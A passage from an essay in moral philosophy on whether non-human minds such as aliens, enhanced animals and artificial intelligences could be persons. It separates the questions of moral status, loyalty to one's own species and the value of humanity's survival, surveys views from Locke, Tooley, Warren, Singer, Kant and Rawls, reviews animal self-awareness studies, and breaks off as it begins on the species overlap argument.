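# Non-human persons, loyalty to the human species, and the value of humanity's survival

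## The three questions and their terms

A person, in the moral sense, is a being with the standing that most people give to adult humans, above all strong protection against being killed or used. Every undisputed person has been human, so the distinction between persons and human beings makes little difference in ordinary life. But philosophers have asked what would follow if some persons were not human. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, discusses candidates that include extinct Neanderthals, non-human apes (perhaps only as borderline cases) and possible future intelligent machines.

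Suppose some such beings exist, with minds much like ours. We can then ask whether they are our moral equals, whether humans may put other humans ahead of them, and whether it would matter if humanity died out and left the world to them. People often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered the others. Keeping the questions separate requires a few terms.

### What a sophont is

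English has no everyday word for a being whose mind matches ours but who need not be human. "Person" already implies a moral judgment, and "alien" leaves out machines and apes. The science fiction term is "sophont", which Karen Anderson coined from Greek elements meaning "wise being". Her husband, the novelist Poul Anderson, used it in *The Trouble Twisters* in 1966, the earliest printed use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *sophont*. Wiktionary's *sophont* defines it as a being with a capacity for reasoning roughly equal to or greater than a human's, and includes a machine only if it has true artificial intelligence rather than mere processing power.

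The term "sophont" includes humans, as in David Brin's novel *Sundiver* (1980), where *Homo sapiens* is one race of sophonts among many. This usage suits moral philosophy because one can ask what sophonts owe one another without first separating humans from the rest. Novelists and critics saw the moral implications early. The dictionary quotes a 1973 review in which Joanna Russ took one book's message to be that we should count "unhuman sophonts" as our brothers.

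The word covers four loose groups:

- **Aliens** are the oldest case. Arneson (1999) holds that if visitors from elsewhere showed a capacity for rational, autonomous agency, we would have to bring them within our moral principles.
- **Altered animals** include the "superchimp" of the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a chimpanzee who acquires, say by gene editing, the mental capacities of a ten-year-old human.
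- **Enhanced humans** are people, or their descendants, whom technology has changed so far that some writers call them post-human.
- **Artificial minds** include machines built from scratch and, if such a thing is possible, human minds uploaded to a computer.

An uploaded mind has a human past and an enhanced human has human ancestors, so it is debatable whether either falls outside humanity. A machine built from scratch belongs to no species, so a rule that made membership of the right species necessary for moral standing would exclude it whatever its mind was like.

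### Feeling, self-awareness, reason and moral agency

Science-fiction writers have used "sentient" to mean intelligent since at least 1920, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Philosophers mean something much more modest. In their chapter *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum define sentience as the capacity to have at least some pleasant or unpleasant experiences, so a creature that could feel only pain would be sentient. They think fish are likely to be sentient. A fish with an irritant chemical on its lips behaves as though in pain, and does so less after a dose of morphine.

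Self-awareness is the further capacity to be aware of oneself as one being who persists through time. A being can be sentient without it. DeGrazia and Millum consider an ordinary bird plainly sentient, since one can be cruel to it, but not a person. Their definition of a person derives from John Locke's, which is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times. Self-awareness also seems to come in degrees. DeGrazia and Millum allow that some animals may have some sense of themselves over time but lack anything like a life story.

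Rationality here means the ability to form and revise beliefs and plans in response to reasons. A two-year-old who wants avocado tomorrow has some sense that she will exist tomorrow, but she cannot yet judge whether avocado is worth wanting. Moral agency requires more than rationality, because a moral agent can also recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for failing to do so. A being with rationality but no moral agency has to be imagined, such as an alien strategist who plans brilliantly but never treats the suffering of others as a reason for or against anything.

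A being might have one of these four capacities without the more basic ones. For example, a machine might conceivably reason very well and feel nothing. DeGrazia and Millum hold that all and only sentient beings have moral status, because a being with no feelings has no interests to respect. On their view, such a machine would be owed nothing for its own sake, however clever it was. Someone who thinks that reason alone commands respect would disagree. Most puzzles about sophonts avoid this dispute by supposing a being with all four capacities, as does the rescue case below.

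### Moral status and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines having moral status as counting morally, however little, on one's own account and not just because of the effects on others. The idea reflects the ordinary thought that torturing a dog seems to wrong the dog itself, while destroying a painting may wrong its owner but not the painting.

Full moral status is the highest standing that most writers recognise. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it, making it suffer or otherwise interfering with it. This presumption usually rules out killing one such being to save several others. Even when something extreme overrides it, such as the need to save a very large number of lives, there is still something to regret. Some philosophers add a strong reason to aid the being and a strong reason to treat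 it fairly. All who have full status have it equally, so differences in age, intelligence or temperament do not make killing one less wrong than killing another. It is less clear whether full status is the highest possible. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* points out that one can at least conceive of beings whose status exceeds ours.

A difference in how we ought to treat two beings doesn't always reflect a difference in their status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. It may be worse for a father to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's child, even though the children have the same status, because his relation to his own child gives him a second reason in addition to the one everybody has. And there may be far more reason to save a woman than a rabbit only because she loses far more by dying, which could be true even if the two had equal status.

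Philosophers have a name for the difference between the father's two reasons. An agent-neutral reason holds for everyone, and an agent-relative reason holds for some agents because of who they are. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, and Derek Parfit supplied the present terms in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with a phone call that would cheer up a friend. Let *p* be any agent and *A* any action. The reason to make the call might come from either of two principles:

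- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

On the first principle it is incidental that the person is a friend, and cheering up a stranger just as much would do just as well. On the second it is the whole point. The formal mark of an agent-relative reason is that the agent, *p*, turns up again inside the "if" clause. (Philosophers have drawn the distinction in other ways, and some who distrust general principles reject this version, but it is exact enough for the present purpose.) The same device gives two quite different principles about species:

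- If *A* will save a human, then *p* has more reason to do *A* than if it would save a similar being who is not human.
- If *A* will save a member of *p*'s own species, then *p* has more reason to do *A* than if it would save a similar being of another species.

When every agent is human, the two principles lead to the same actions. I suspect this is a large part of why people rarely notice which one they hold.

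A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue that this value need not depend only on what the thing is like in itself. An original work of art, for example, may be valuable for its own sake partly because a particular artist made it, which is not true of a perfect copy. They say much the same of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, though this example is open to doubt because the dress's value could be merely sentimental. If their general point is right, humanity could have final value because of its history or its relations to other things, and not only because of qualities that another species might share.

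Final value also differs from moral status. A wilderness might be worth preserving for its own sake even if it contains no one who could be wronged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, some people find this kind of value in certain animal species. Valuing a species in this way means valuing something beyond its individual members.

### Status, loyalty and survival

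The question of status is which beings have full moral status, and in particular whether non-human sophonts do. The question of loyalty is whether humans may favour other humans over non-humans of equal moral status. The question of survival is whether humanity's continuation has final value, beyond the value of the lives people would lead.

The sentence "human lives matter more" could answer either of the first two questions. The bioethicist Baruch Brody distinguished the two readings in his defence of animal experiments, which *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research* (2015) examines. He asked why human interests should count for more than those of animals, and also why they should count for more *for human beings*. He thought that the second question may be answerable even if the first is not. His defence therefore rests on an agent-relative reason and does not claim that humans have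 higher status. Brody was writing about laboratory animals, whom few people regard as our equals, but his distinction would also apply to beings who were our equals.

One person can also hold both readings. The blog post *Sophont Rights* (2007) argues that every sophont, whether human, artificial, animal or alien, has the rights to life, liberty and property, and that humans who fall short of sophoncy logically have no more rights than their non-human equivalents. It then concedes that in practice we will always treat members of our own species specially. That prediction is probably right, but it leaves open whether we would be justified, which is the question of loyalty.

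People can combine different answers to the three questions without contradicting themselves. One person may hold that an alien sophont is fully our equal and that humans may still put humans first, much as a father may put his daughter first without thinking her superior to other girls. Another may accept the equality, reject the favouritism, and still regard the end of humanity as the loss of something irreplaceable. A third may reserve full status for humans yet see nothing to regret if everyone freely chose to have no children and the species died out peacefully. An argument for one answer may lend some support to another, and anyone who denies that aliens have full status has less need to appeal to loyalty to explain why humans should come first. Even so, accepting one answer doesn't commit someone to another, which needs its own defence.

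### One rescue, three rescuers

An imagined case helps to test claims about status and loyalty. A rescuer has time to save only one of two strangers from a burning building. One is human. The other is an alien who feels, is self-aware, reasons and acts on moral reasons just as the human does. Both want to live, and each has as much good life to lose as the other. The rescuer has made no promises, and nobody else's safety depends on the choice. Both species number in the billions.

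These stipulations rule out other explanations. If the alien had less to lose by dying, the case would be like that of the woman and the rabbit, and we could learn nothing about status from it. If the human were one of the last of her kind, anyone who thought humanity's survival had final value would have a reason to save her that had nothing to do with status or loyalty.

Now vary the rescuer, who may be human, of the alien's species, or of some third species equally strange to both.

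| Rescuer | If humans have higher status | If everyone may favour their own species | If neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | More reason to save the human | May favour the human | No reason to prefer either |
| Of the alien's species | More reason to save the human | May favour the alien | No reason to prefer either |
| Of a third species | More reason to save the human | No reason to prefer either | No reason to prefer either |

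A human rescuer is a poor test, because a belief in humans' higher status and a belief in loyalty to one's species both lead her to save the human. The rescuer of the alien's species is a better test, but the result is still ambiguous. If we think he may save his fellow alien, that could be because the two strangers have equal status or because his loyalty makes up for the human's higher status. The third-species rescuer has no loyalty to either stranger. If she has more reason to save the human, that reason must come from something about the human that counts for every agent, which is a claim about status. If she may as well toss a coin, then anything that entitles a human rescuer to choose the human must come from that rescuer's own ties.

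This reasoning assumes that the reasons arising from a being's moral status apply to every moral agent, including, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an intelligent Martian. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, holds that people who say membership of the human species itself confers status are committed to the same view, so that membership must be a source of reasons that could bind any moral agent. Anyone who defends a preference for humans on that ground should therefore be willing to tell the third-species rescuer that she acts against the better reason if she saves the alien. Some will be willing, while others will find that their preference was based on loyalty all along.

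The case of the third-species rescuer also suggests that loyalty adds to a status both strangers already have, rather than being the whole basis for protecting them. That status gives the rescuer a strong reason to save one of them and leaves open only which one. If a human's entire claim to protection came from fellowship with other humans, the rescuer could leave both strangers in the fire, and that claim would give a Martian no reason to spare a human infant. Both implications are very hard to believe.

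Even as an addition, loyalty could be a permission or a duty, and the case does not settle how many aliens a human rescuer might pass over to save one human. The case is also about aid, where partiality is easier to defend. A mother may carry her own child out of a fire first, but she may not kill another child to get a heart for hers. Brody's use of loyalty to defend experiments is therefore more ambitious, because it applies loyalty to decisions about whom we harm as well as whom we help.

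Much of the literature discusses these matters under the heading of "speciesism". The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 in a privately printed pamphlet against experiments on animals, and its supporters meant it to recall racism and sexism. The philosopher Peter Singer made it widely known in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he defined it as a prejudice or bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. *Science and Speciesism* names Bernard Williams and Shelly Kagan among the minority of ethicists who have defended some version of it.

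Defending speciesism as Singer defines it sounds almost contradictory, because nobody calls an attitude a prejudice while thinking it justified. Other writers use "speciesism" to mean giving priority to some species over others, and leave open whether one should. This looser sense also has the advantage of covering a rescuer from a third species who ranks every human above every alien. Singer's definition leaves her out because she isn't biased towards her own species, even though she chooses between the two strangers by species, just as a human loyalist would.

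## The view that self-awareness makes a person, whatever the species

Personism is the view that capacities such as self-awareness or reason give a being the standing of a person, whatever its species. A personist would tell the rescuer from a third species that the human and the alien in the burning building have equal claims to her help. Most modern arguments for this view come from the abortion debate of the 1970s, but they depend on a distinction nearly three centuries older.

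### Locke's parrot

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, distinguished the idea of a man from the idea of a person. He thought a man is an animal with a certain bodily form. We would still call a creature of our own shape a man, though a dull one, if it had no more reason all its life than a cat. We would call a parrot that could reason and philosophise a very intelligent parrot. Its reason wouldn't make it human, but might well make it a person in Locke's sense, a thinking being aware of itself as the same being at different times. The parrot would meet this definition if, for example, it remembered yesterday's argument as its own and intended to continue it tomorrow.

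Locke did not think it mattered what a self-aware being was made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to John Locke*, he thought humans could not understand how either matter or an immaterial substance could think, and held that God would have to add the power of thought in either case. He therefore had little reason to rule out a thinking being because of its material.

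Locke's purpose, unlike that of later personists, was to determine when someone today is the same person who did something years ago, because he believed that just reward and punishment depend on it. A person in Locke's sense can recognize past actions as their own and answer for them. Showing that killing such a being is worse than killing a cat requires a further argument.

### From self-awareness to a right to life

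Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, offered an argument of that kind. He used "person" as a purely moral word, so that to call something a person is just to say that it has a serious right to life. He then tried to work out what a thing must be like to have that right:

1. To have a right to something is, roughly, to be a subject of experiences who is capable of desiring it, and whose desire for it would oblige others not to take it away.
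2. The right to life is really a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences. If someone reprogrammed a woman's brain and replaced all her memories, beliefs and character, he would have destroyed her even though her body lived on.
3. Nobody can desire something without the concepts needed to understand it.
4. So a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time, and believes that it is such a self.

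As it stands, the link between rights and desires gives the wrong answer about people who are asleep, people in a passing depression who say they want to die, and slaves conditioned to want slavery. Tooley therefore widened it so that one can also violate a person's right to something she would want if she were not unconscious, emotionally unbalanced or conditioned against it. She must still have the concepts that the desire involves.

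Under this argument, different creatures have different rights, depending on what they can want. Tooley thought it seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour but not seriously wrong to kill it, because the kitten can want pain to stop but cannot want a future. He thought adult cats, dogs and polar bears might turn out to have a right to life. He also concluded that newborn infants have no right to life, which many readers take as a reason to reject the whole approach.

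The step from desires to rights is open to doubt even for adults. Suppose a company secretly copies and sells the genetic data of a villager who has never heard of genes. She seems to have a right against this, even though she has no concept of what the company took. Tooley could answer that her more general desire to control what others do with her body covers this case. But it is at least as natural to say that her right protects an interest, whether or not she can conceive of that interest. If rights protect interests, a kitten with years of good life ahead may have some claim to those years even though it cannot imagine them.

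This dispute matters little for sophonts, because an alien with a mind like ours has the concept of a continuing self and so meets Tooley's condition. It matters more whether the condition is sufficient. Tooley was inclined to think it is, but he did not argue for this at length, because his defence of abortion only needed the condition to be necessary.

Mary Anne Warren came closer to the case of the alien. In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973) she imagined a space traveller who lands on an unknown planet, meets creatures unlike any he has seen, and has to decide whether he may treat them as food or must treat them as people. She thought he should look for five things:

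- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
- reasoning, in the sense of a developed ability to solve new and fairly complex problems
- activity that the creature motivates itself
- the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics
- a concept of itself

A creature need not have all five to be a person, and Warren thought the first two or three might be enough. She was more confident that something with none of them is not a person. One advantage of the list is that a traveller could use it, and it doesn't include anatomy. But it only tells us what to look for, not why those things should matter.

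In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer defines a person as a rational and self-conscious being. He thinks being a person matters mainly because it makes death a different kind of loss, since killing a person defeats all her hopes and plans for the future. But he holds that an equal amount of pain counts equally in an alien, a human or a mouse, so being a person gives nobody a stronger claim to relief from it.

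### Changing only the species

The most direct case for counting non-human sophonts as persons doesn't need a definition of personhood at all. It compares two beings who differ in species and in nothing else that seems important. Applied to the human and the alien in the fire, it goes like this:

1. An ordinary adult human has full moral status.
2. The alien has every mental capacity that the human has, and to the same degree.
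3. If two beings differ in moral status, some difference between them must justify it.
4. The human and the alien differ only in species and in what comes with it, such as anatomy and ancestry.
5. Differences of that sort do not justify a difference in moral status.
6. So the alien has full moral status.

The second and fourth steps are stipulations, and the third only denies that status is arbitrary. The human is related to us and the alien isn't, but this bears on loyalty and not on status, as the case of the third-species rescuer showed. That leaves the claim that differences of species do not justify differences in status.

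Tooley defended this claim by comparing species with race. He argued that holding, as a basic principle, that it is seriously wrong to kill an unborn human but not an unborn kitten is like holding that one may enslave black people but not white people. He also thought it obvious that we could not deny rational Martians a right to life because of their physiology. The comparison is weakest for the animals we know, since species usually differ in mental capacities and races do not. This weakness disappears when the beings compared are sophonts, because their capacities are the same by stipulation.

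If a woman learned from a hospital scan that her husband of thirty years came from another planet and had no human ancestors, she might feel deceived and wonder what else he had kept from her. But it is very hard to believe that killing him would then be a less serious wrong than it had seemed the day before.

Someone who believes that being human matters in itself, and means this as a claim about status, has to accept that the scan revealed a reason for everyone to value the husband's life less. This doesn't refute the belief, and Bernard Williams argued that personism is no better justified.

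The conclusion is also narrower than many personists would like. It concerns beings with equal capacities, so it is compatible with the view that a being can have full status either by having a mind like ours or by being human. Someone who holds this view can accept the alien as an equal and still give full status to a human infant. To rule it out, a personist must add that species *never* affects status, which does not follow from a case in which it makes no difference. Kagan called the general mistake "the additive fallacy". For example, the order in which people arrive doesn't affect who gets a seat when there are plenty of seats, but it may when there are too few.

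We also can't use the argument to identify which capacity matters, because it holds all of them fixed. To do that, we need an account of why minds like ours deserve respect.

### Kant and rational beings as such

Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements bind all rational beings, whatever their species, and that humans fall under them because they are rational. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he traced human dignity to autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by principles one has reason to accept, and attributed the same dignity to all other rational beings. He took seriously the possibility that non-human rational beings exist, and had speculated in print thirty years earlier about the inhabitants of other planets.

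One can read his reasoning as a demand for consistency. When I choose my ends and pursue them, I treat my own rational agency as something that matters for its own sake. I do so because it is rational agency, not because it is mine or because my body is human. Every other rational being has the same reason to value its own agency. So I cannot consistently demand respect for my agency and deny it to that of any other rational being, human or alien.

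Many philosophers think this conclusion doesn't follow. An egoist could say, without contradiction, that his agency matters to him and the alien's matters to the alien. But he could say the same about his human neighbours. If this objection defeats Kant's reasoning about the alien, it also defeats it as an account of what we owe to anybody, so the objection doesn't support respecting all humans and only humans.

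The account gives animals less protection. Kant thought we owe no duties directly to creatures without reason, and that cruelty to a dog is wrong because it makes us more likely to be cruel to people. Some of his followers have tried to avoid this result. Christine Korsgaard argued in 2018, on Kantian grounds, that we should treat every sentient animal as an end in itself.

### Rawls and machines that feel nothing

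The American political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar position by thinking about cooperation. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he described society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal persons, and said that taking part requires two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. Someone who lacked it could not be relied on to keep the terms. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what would make one's life worthwhile. Someone with no such conception would have no ends to advance by cooperating, and others would have nothing to justify to them. Rawls held that having both powers is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in matters of political justice.

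Rawls had human citizens in mind, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that his account would also cover certain machines, even if those machines felt nothing.

They divide Rawls's sense of justice into understanding principles of justice, applying them, and acting from them. Understanding and applying principles are cognitive tasks that don't obviously require experience. Acting *from* the principles, and not just in line with them, is harder to explain without experience, because it sounds like a fact about one's inner life. But Rawls included this condition to exclude people who keep to the terms of cooperation only while it suits them. On their reading of Rawls, such people lack a commitment that would survive a change of circumstances, and a machine could have that commitment without any warm feeling about justice. They add that we cannot demand proof of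 the machine's motives, since Kant was probably right that we are never certain of our own.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar begin their argument about the good with an artist who lives for her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy. Rawls would count hers as a reasonable conception of the good. If a conception of the good need not refer to feelings, they see no reason why its holder must have feelings. The obvious objection is that nothing can be good *for* a machine that feels nothing. They reply that some theories of welfare count achievements and satisfied desires that nobody feels. They also think the objection misreads Rawls, who measured citizens' fair shares in liberties, opportunities and income, regardless of how much satisfaction people got from them. A machine devoted to scientific research could also use an income, for example to buy computing power.

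They then imagine a society in which such machines have followed the rules and helped produce its wealth. The humans tell them that, whatever arguments they offer, they will receive no share, because they do not feel and therefore do not *really* understand justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that no one could justify these terms to the machines, and that testing whether candidates have the right inner states before admitting them would be insulting in any case.

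They set out four responses. We could *revise* Rawls's conception of the person by adding a requirement of sentience. We could *reject* it and adopt a conception that takes sides on disputed questions about the mind. We could *extend* it, giving artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans. Or we could *rethink* what persons owe one another when some of them can copy themselves, merge and live indefinitely. "One person, one vote", for instance, has no clear meaning if one person can make a thousand copies of themselves before an election. They think all four responses may be defensible, and tentatively favour rethinking.

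They believe no present AI system qualifies. Current systems can discuss justice very well but act too inconsistently, and the idea that one could pursue a conception of the good over something like a human lifetime is, in their word, "fanciful". They also don't expect the two powers to appear by themselves in later models. Someone would probably have to build them in on purpose.

The argument seems weak where it equates acting from a principle with being reliably disposed to follow it. An engineer could make a lift that never, under any conditions, carries more than its safe load, but the lift would have no commitment to safety. Unlike the lift, the machines in question would understand the principles they follow, so the objection depends on whether understanding and reliability together amount to commitment.

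The other doubt concerns Rawls's neutrality about disputed doctrines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that a sentience requirement would impose one contested view on citizens who reasonably reject it. But the claim that a thing with no inner life can be owed an income is equally contested, so a state that pays it also takes a side. Their warning against demanding proof of feeling is most convincing when we are unsure whether a machine feels, but their central claim is about machines that are stipulated to feel nothing.

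### Self-awareness without feeling, and feeling without self-awareness

The accounts above agree that the alien in the fire is a person, because it has every capacity that any of them requires. They disagree about simpler minds, such as a machine that has a detailed model of itself, reasons and makes plans but has no experiences, or an animal that feels pain and pleasure vividly but has no concept of itself as lasting through time.

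| Account | Models itself and reasons, feels nothing | Feels, has no concept of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tooley | No rights | Right not to suffer torture, no right to life |
| Warren | Unclear, since it may meet four of the five criteria | Probably not a person |
| Singer | No interests to consider | Its pain counts equally, but it is not a person |
| Kant | Respect, if it truly governs itself by principles | No direct duties |
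| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | A person, if it has both moral powers | Compassion, but not justice |

Self-awareness matters little by itself in any of these accounts. A robot vacuum cleaner tracks its own position and battery, so it has a model of itself in a thin sense, but nobody thinks we owe it anything. For Tooley, self-awareness matters because it allows a being to want a future for itself. For Kant and Rawls, the ability to act on principles and choose one's own ends is what matters, and self-awareness is at most one of the things that ability requires.

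The disagreement about the machine is therefore about whether wanting and reasoning matter morally without experience. Tooley noticed that if "desire" just means a tendency to behave in a certain way, a machine that looks for an electrical outlet desires to recharge, and his analysis would allow it to have rights. He avoided this by adding to his definition that a holder of rights must be a subject of experiences. He thought it a conceptual truth that things without consciousness have no rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny this, so Tooley's definition cannot settle the disagreement against them.

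A natural compromise is that feeling is necessary for any moral status, and that self-awareness or reason raises a feeling creature to full status. DeGrazia and Millum's view that all and only sentient beings have moral status would fit well with this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to the compromise. They imagine an unfeeling machine that has both moral powers and then receives an upgrade that gives it the faintest experience, about as much as a shrimp has. On the compromise view, the machine goes at once from no moral status to full status. They think so small a change could not make so large a difference.

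A defender of the compromise can reply that the upgrade makes a large difference, because nothing could go well or badly for the machine before it, and now things can. Small additions often have large effects when everything else is already in place. This is a good reply if the new experience makes the machine mind whether its projects succeed. It is much less convincing if the machine gains only a faint itch and still feels nothing about its aims. Perhaps, then, what matters is whether a being feels concern for the life it is leading, not whether it has any experience at all.

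Dropping the requirement of feeling altogether also creates a problem. If someone permanently switches off the unfeeling machine, its projects fail, but it is hard to say who is worse off. The animal is clearly worse off when it is in agony, even if it has no idea that it existed yesterday.

### What the animal studies show

The persons discussed so far have been either human or imaginary. Whether Earth already has non-human persons depends partly on how far self-awareness extends among animals. Browning and Veit (2025) review the evidence in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*.

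The best-known experiment is the mirror mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised. Researchers let an animal get used to a mirror, anaesthetise it, and put an odourless mark on a part of its body that it can see only in the reflection. When it wakes, they check that it doesn't touch the mark before the mirror returns, then bring the mirror back. The animal passes if it uses the reflection to investigate the mark on its own body.

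Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, elephants, dolphins and magpies have passed the mirror test. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, surprised many people by also passing. It scraped the marked part of its body against objects in its tank. Gorillas, gibbons, macaques, pigs, sea lions and African grey parrots have failed. The results show no obvious pattern, and researchers dispute both the passes and the failures.

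Some critics think the mirror test misses animals who do recognise themselves. Gorillas tend to avoid eye contact and may never study a mirror long enough to learn what it does. Dogs and wolves rely on smell, so researchers have tried testing them with their own urine instead of a reflection. One species of snake has passed a scent-based version of the test, while another has failed it. Other critics think animals can pass without much self-awareness. A fish might learn that movements in the mirror match its own, and so tell itself apart from other fish, without any richer idea of itself.

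A further reason not to rely on mirrors is that recognising one's body now is not the same as thinking of oneself as having a past and a future, which Locke and Tooley required. Studies of memory and planning come closer to testing for that. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when. Eurasian jays store food that they will want later even when they want something else now. Orangutans in Sumatra announce their travel plans with long calls at least a day ahead. These abilities suggest some sense of oneself over time, though researchers cannot tell whether a jay consciously relives hiding a nut or just stores the information.

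Other experiments test whether animals can monitor their own minds. Rhesus monkeys telling visual patterns apart on a computer could choose to pass, which brought neither a reward nor a penalty. They passed more often as the patterns became harder to distinguish, as if they knew they were unsure, and dolphins did much the same. Rats succeeded at a simple version of this task but failed a more demanding one. Sceptics reply that an animal could learn to avoid difficult patterns without reflecting on its own uncertainty.

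Browning and Veit conclude that the evidence usually fits more than one explanation and supports no firm conclusions about which species are self-aware. They still think it reasonable to believe that self-awareness, and probably personhood, is not unique to humans. They treat both as matters of degree. If they are right, a great ape may have some of what makes a person but not all of it, and personists must decide how much is enough. Browning and Veit would protect animals from suffering without waiting for that answer, because they hold that suffering matters whenever it occurs.

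### Beings with greater capacities than ours

If self-awareness and reason come in degrees, some beings could have more of them than we do. Many people find it plausible that humans have higher moral status than dogs because human minds can do so much more. Aliens' minds might exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a dog's. They might understand one another's motives at a glance, plan over thousands of years and never act against their better judgement. By the same reasoning, their moral status should be higher than ours. It might then be permissible to kill a human to save one of them, even where killing one human to save another would be wrong.

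Basing status on feeling would not remove the problem. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the idea that a person's standing should rise with her degree of sentience, because they see it as a kind of caste system. Humans who feel pleasure and pain only faintly would rank below other humans, and a machine that felt more than we do would rank above us all.

The usual reply is that personhood depends on reaching a threshold. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the capacity for moral personality a "range property" and illustrated the idea with a circle. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, people differ in their sense of justice, and a very fair-minded person may make a better judge, but everyone with the minimum capacity counts equally for the purposes of justice. On this view, the superior aliens far exceed the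 minimum, but we also meet it, so they are no more persons than we are.

Allen Buchanan developed this reply in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), where he argued that people greatly improved by technology would have the same moral status as everyone else. On his view, moral status depends on the capacity to take part in practices where people give reasons to one another and hold one another to account. He treated this capacity as all-or-nothing, so exercising it brilliantly doesn't make a being more of a person. He also thought it hard to say what a status above personhood would consist in. He worried more that unimproved people might keep their moral status but lose some of their rights, if a society run by the improved came to regard them as incompetent to make important decisions.

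The threshold reply still allows the aliens to come first in some cases. If each of them has ten thousand happy years to lose, there may be more reason to save one of them than one of us, just as there may be more reason to save the woman than the rabbit. In both cases the reason depends on how much each stands to lose, but it does not remove the strong presumption against killing us for the aliens' benefit.

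Critics find the threshold suspiciously convenient. One can turn any property that varies into a range property by drawing a line and declaring that everyone above it has the property equally. But this only describes people in a certain way and gives no reason to ignore the differences above the line. Arneson raised this objection against Rawls in the same 1999 paper in which he would admit rational visitors from elsewhere. If rational agency is so valuable that having it puts us far above dogs, it seems odd that having much more of it should make no difference. And if drawing a line is enough to end ranking, an advocate for dogs could propose drawing it at sentience, which would make dogs our equals.

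Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a threshold is principled when crossing it makes a difference to whatever justifies the status. Someone below the minimum for the two moral powers cannot take part in fair cooperation at all, whereas someone far above it takes part more skilfully. This test explains why the line does not fall at sentience, since a dog cannot propose or accept terms. It also partly answers Arneson's point, because on this account we value reason for making a certain relationship possible, not as a quantity to maximise.

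The explanation is less secure when one side is far superior to the other. Rawls thought that justice arises among beings with roughly similar powers, so that none can dominate the rest and all gain by cooperating. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who quote him on this, worry that artificial persons might not need us, and recall Aristotle's remark that a god has no need of the city. Superior aliens might not need us either. They could still cooperate with us on fair terms, so both they and we would count as persons, but they might have no self-interested reason to cooperate. Kant's account handles this case better because it bases respect on what the other being is, not on what one stands to gain from it.

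The aliens might still have some capacity that differs in kind from ours and makes possible a relationship among them that we cannot enter. Buchanan could not see what such a capacity would be. The philosopher Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that we should expect this, because a creature below the threshold of personhood cannot understand what personhood involves. Our failure to describe a higher status is therefore poor evidence that there isn't one. He added that we already know of beings with no moral status, beings with some, and persons with more, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the series ended with us.

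Agar's argument should reduce our confidence that nothing could outrank us, but it doesn't show that anything does. A dog cannot ask us to justify what we do to it, but we could ask the aliens, and they could either refuse to answer or give a justification we could assess. If they said we couldn't understand why it was permissible for them to kill us, we couldn't prove them wrong. But we also couldn't distinguish them from beings who made the same claim but were merely stronger than us.

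## Beings judged by their kind: infants, disability and legal personhood

If full moral status requires only a threshold level of self-awareness or reason, superior aliens may not outrank us, but some humans fall below the threshold. A newborn has no concept of herself as lasting through time, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never acquire one. Yet most people believe that these humans have full moral status, and that dogs do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the commonsense view and, after surveying the theories that might support it, suggests that none fully succeeds.

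### The species overlap argument

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham observed that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a human infant a month old. Later philosophers built an argument on comparisons like his. They long called it the argument from marginal cases, but "marginal" is an unkind word for a baby or a disabled adult. "Species overlap" is also more accurate, because the point is that the mental capacities of some humans overlap with those of some animals. The argument runs as follows:

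1. Suppose that a being has full moral status only if it now has capacities such as self-awareness or reason.
2. Some humans do not have these capacities, or have them no more than some animals do.
3. So, on this supposition, those humans do not have full moral status.
4. If they do have it, something other than their present capacities must give it to them.
5. Whatever that is, either the comparable animals have it too, or it must be a morally relevant difference between them and the humans.

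We could respond by lowering our view of the humans, by raising our view of the animals, or by rejecting the supposition and looking for the further difference between them. None of these responses counts against full status for the alien in the burning building, whose capacities may be sufficient for that status even if they are not necessary.

The argument matters for sophonts because many people protect the infant by appealing to her species, and this might seem to put humans ahead of aliens as well. To see whether it does, we can ask what each theory implies about four beings:

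- a healthy newborn baby
- a woman who feels pleasure and pain but whose brain never developed the capacities of a person, and never will
- McMahan's superchimp, the chimpanzee with the mind of a ten-year-old child
- an adult alien from a species whose members are typically as rational as we are

### Accepting a lower status

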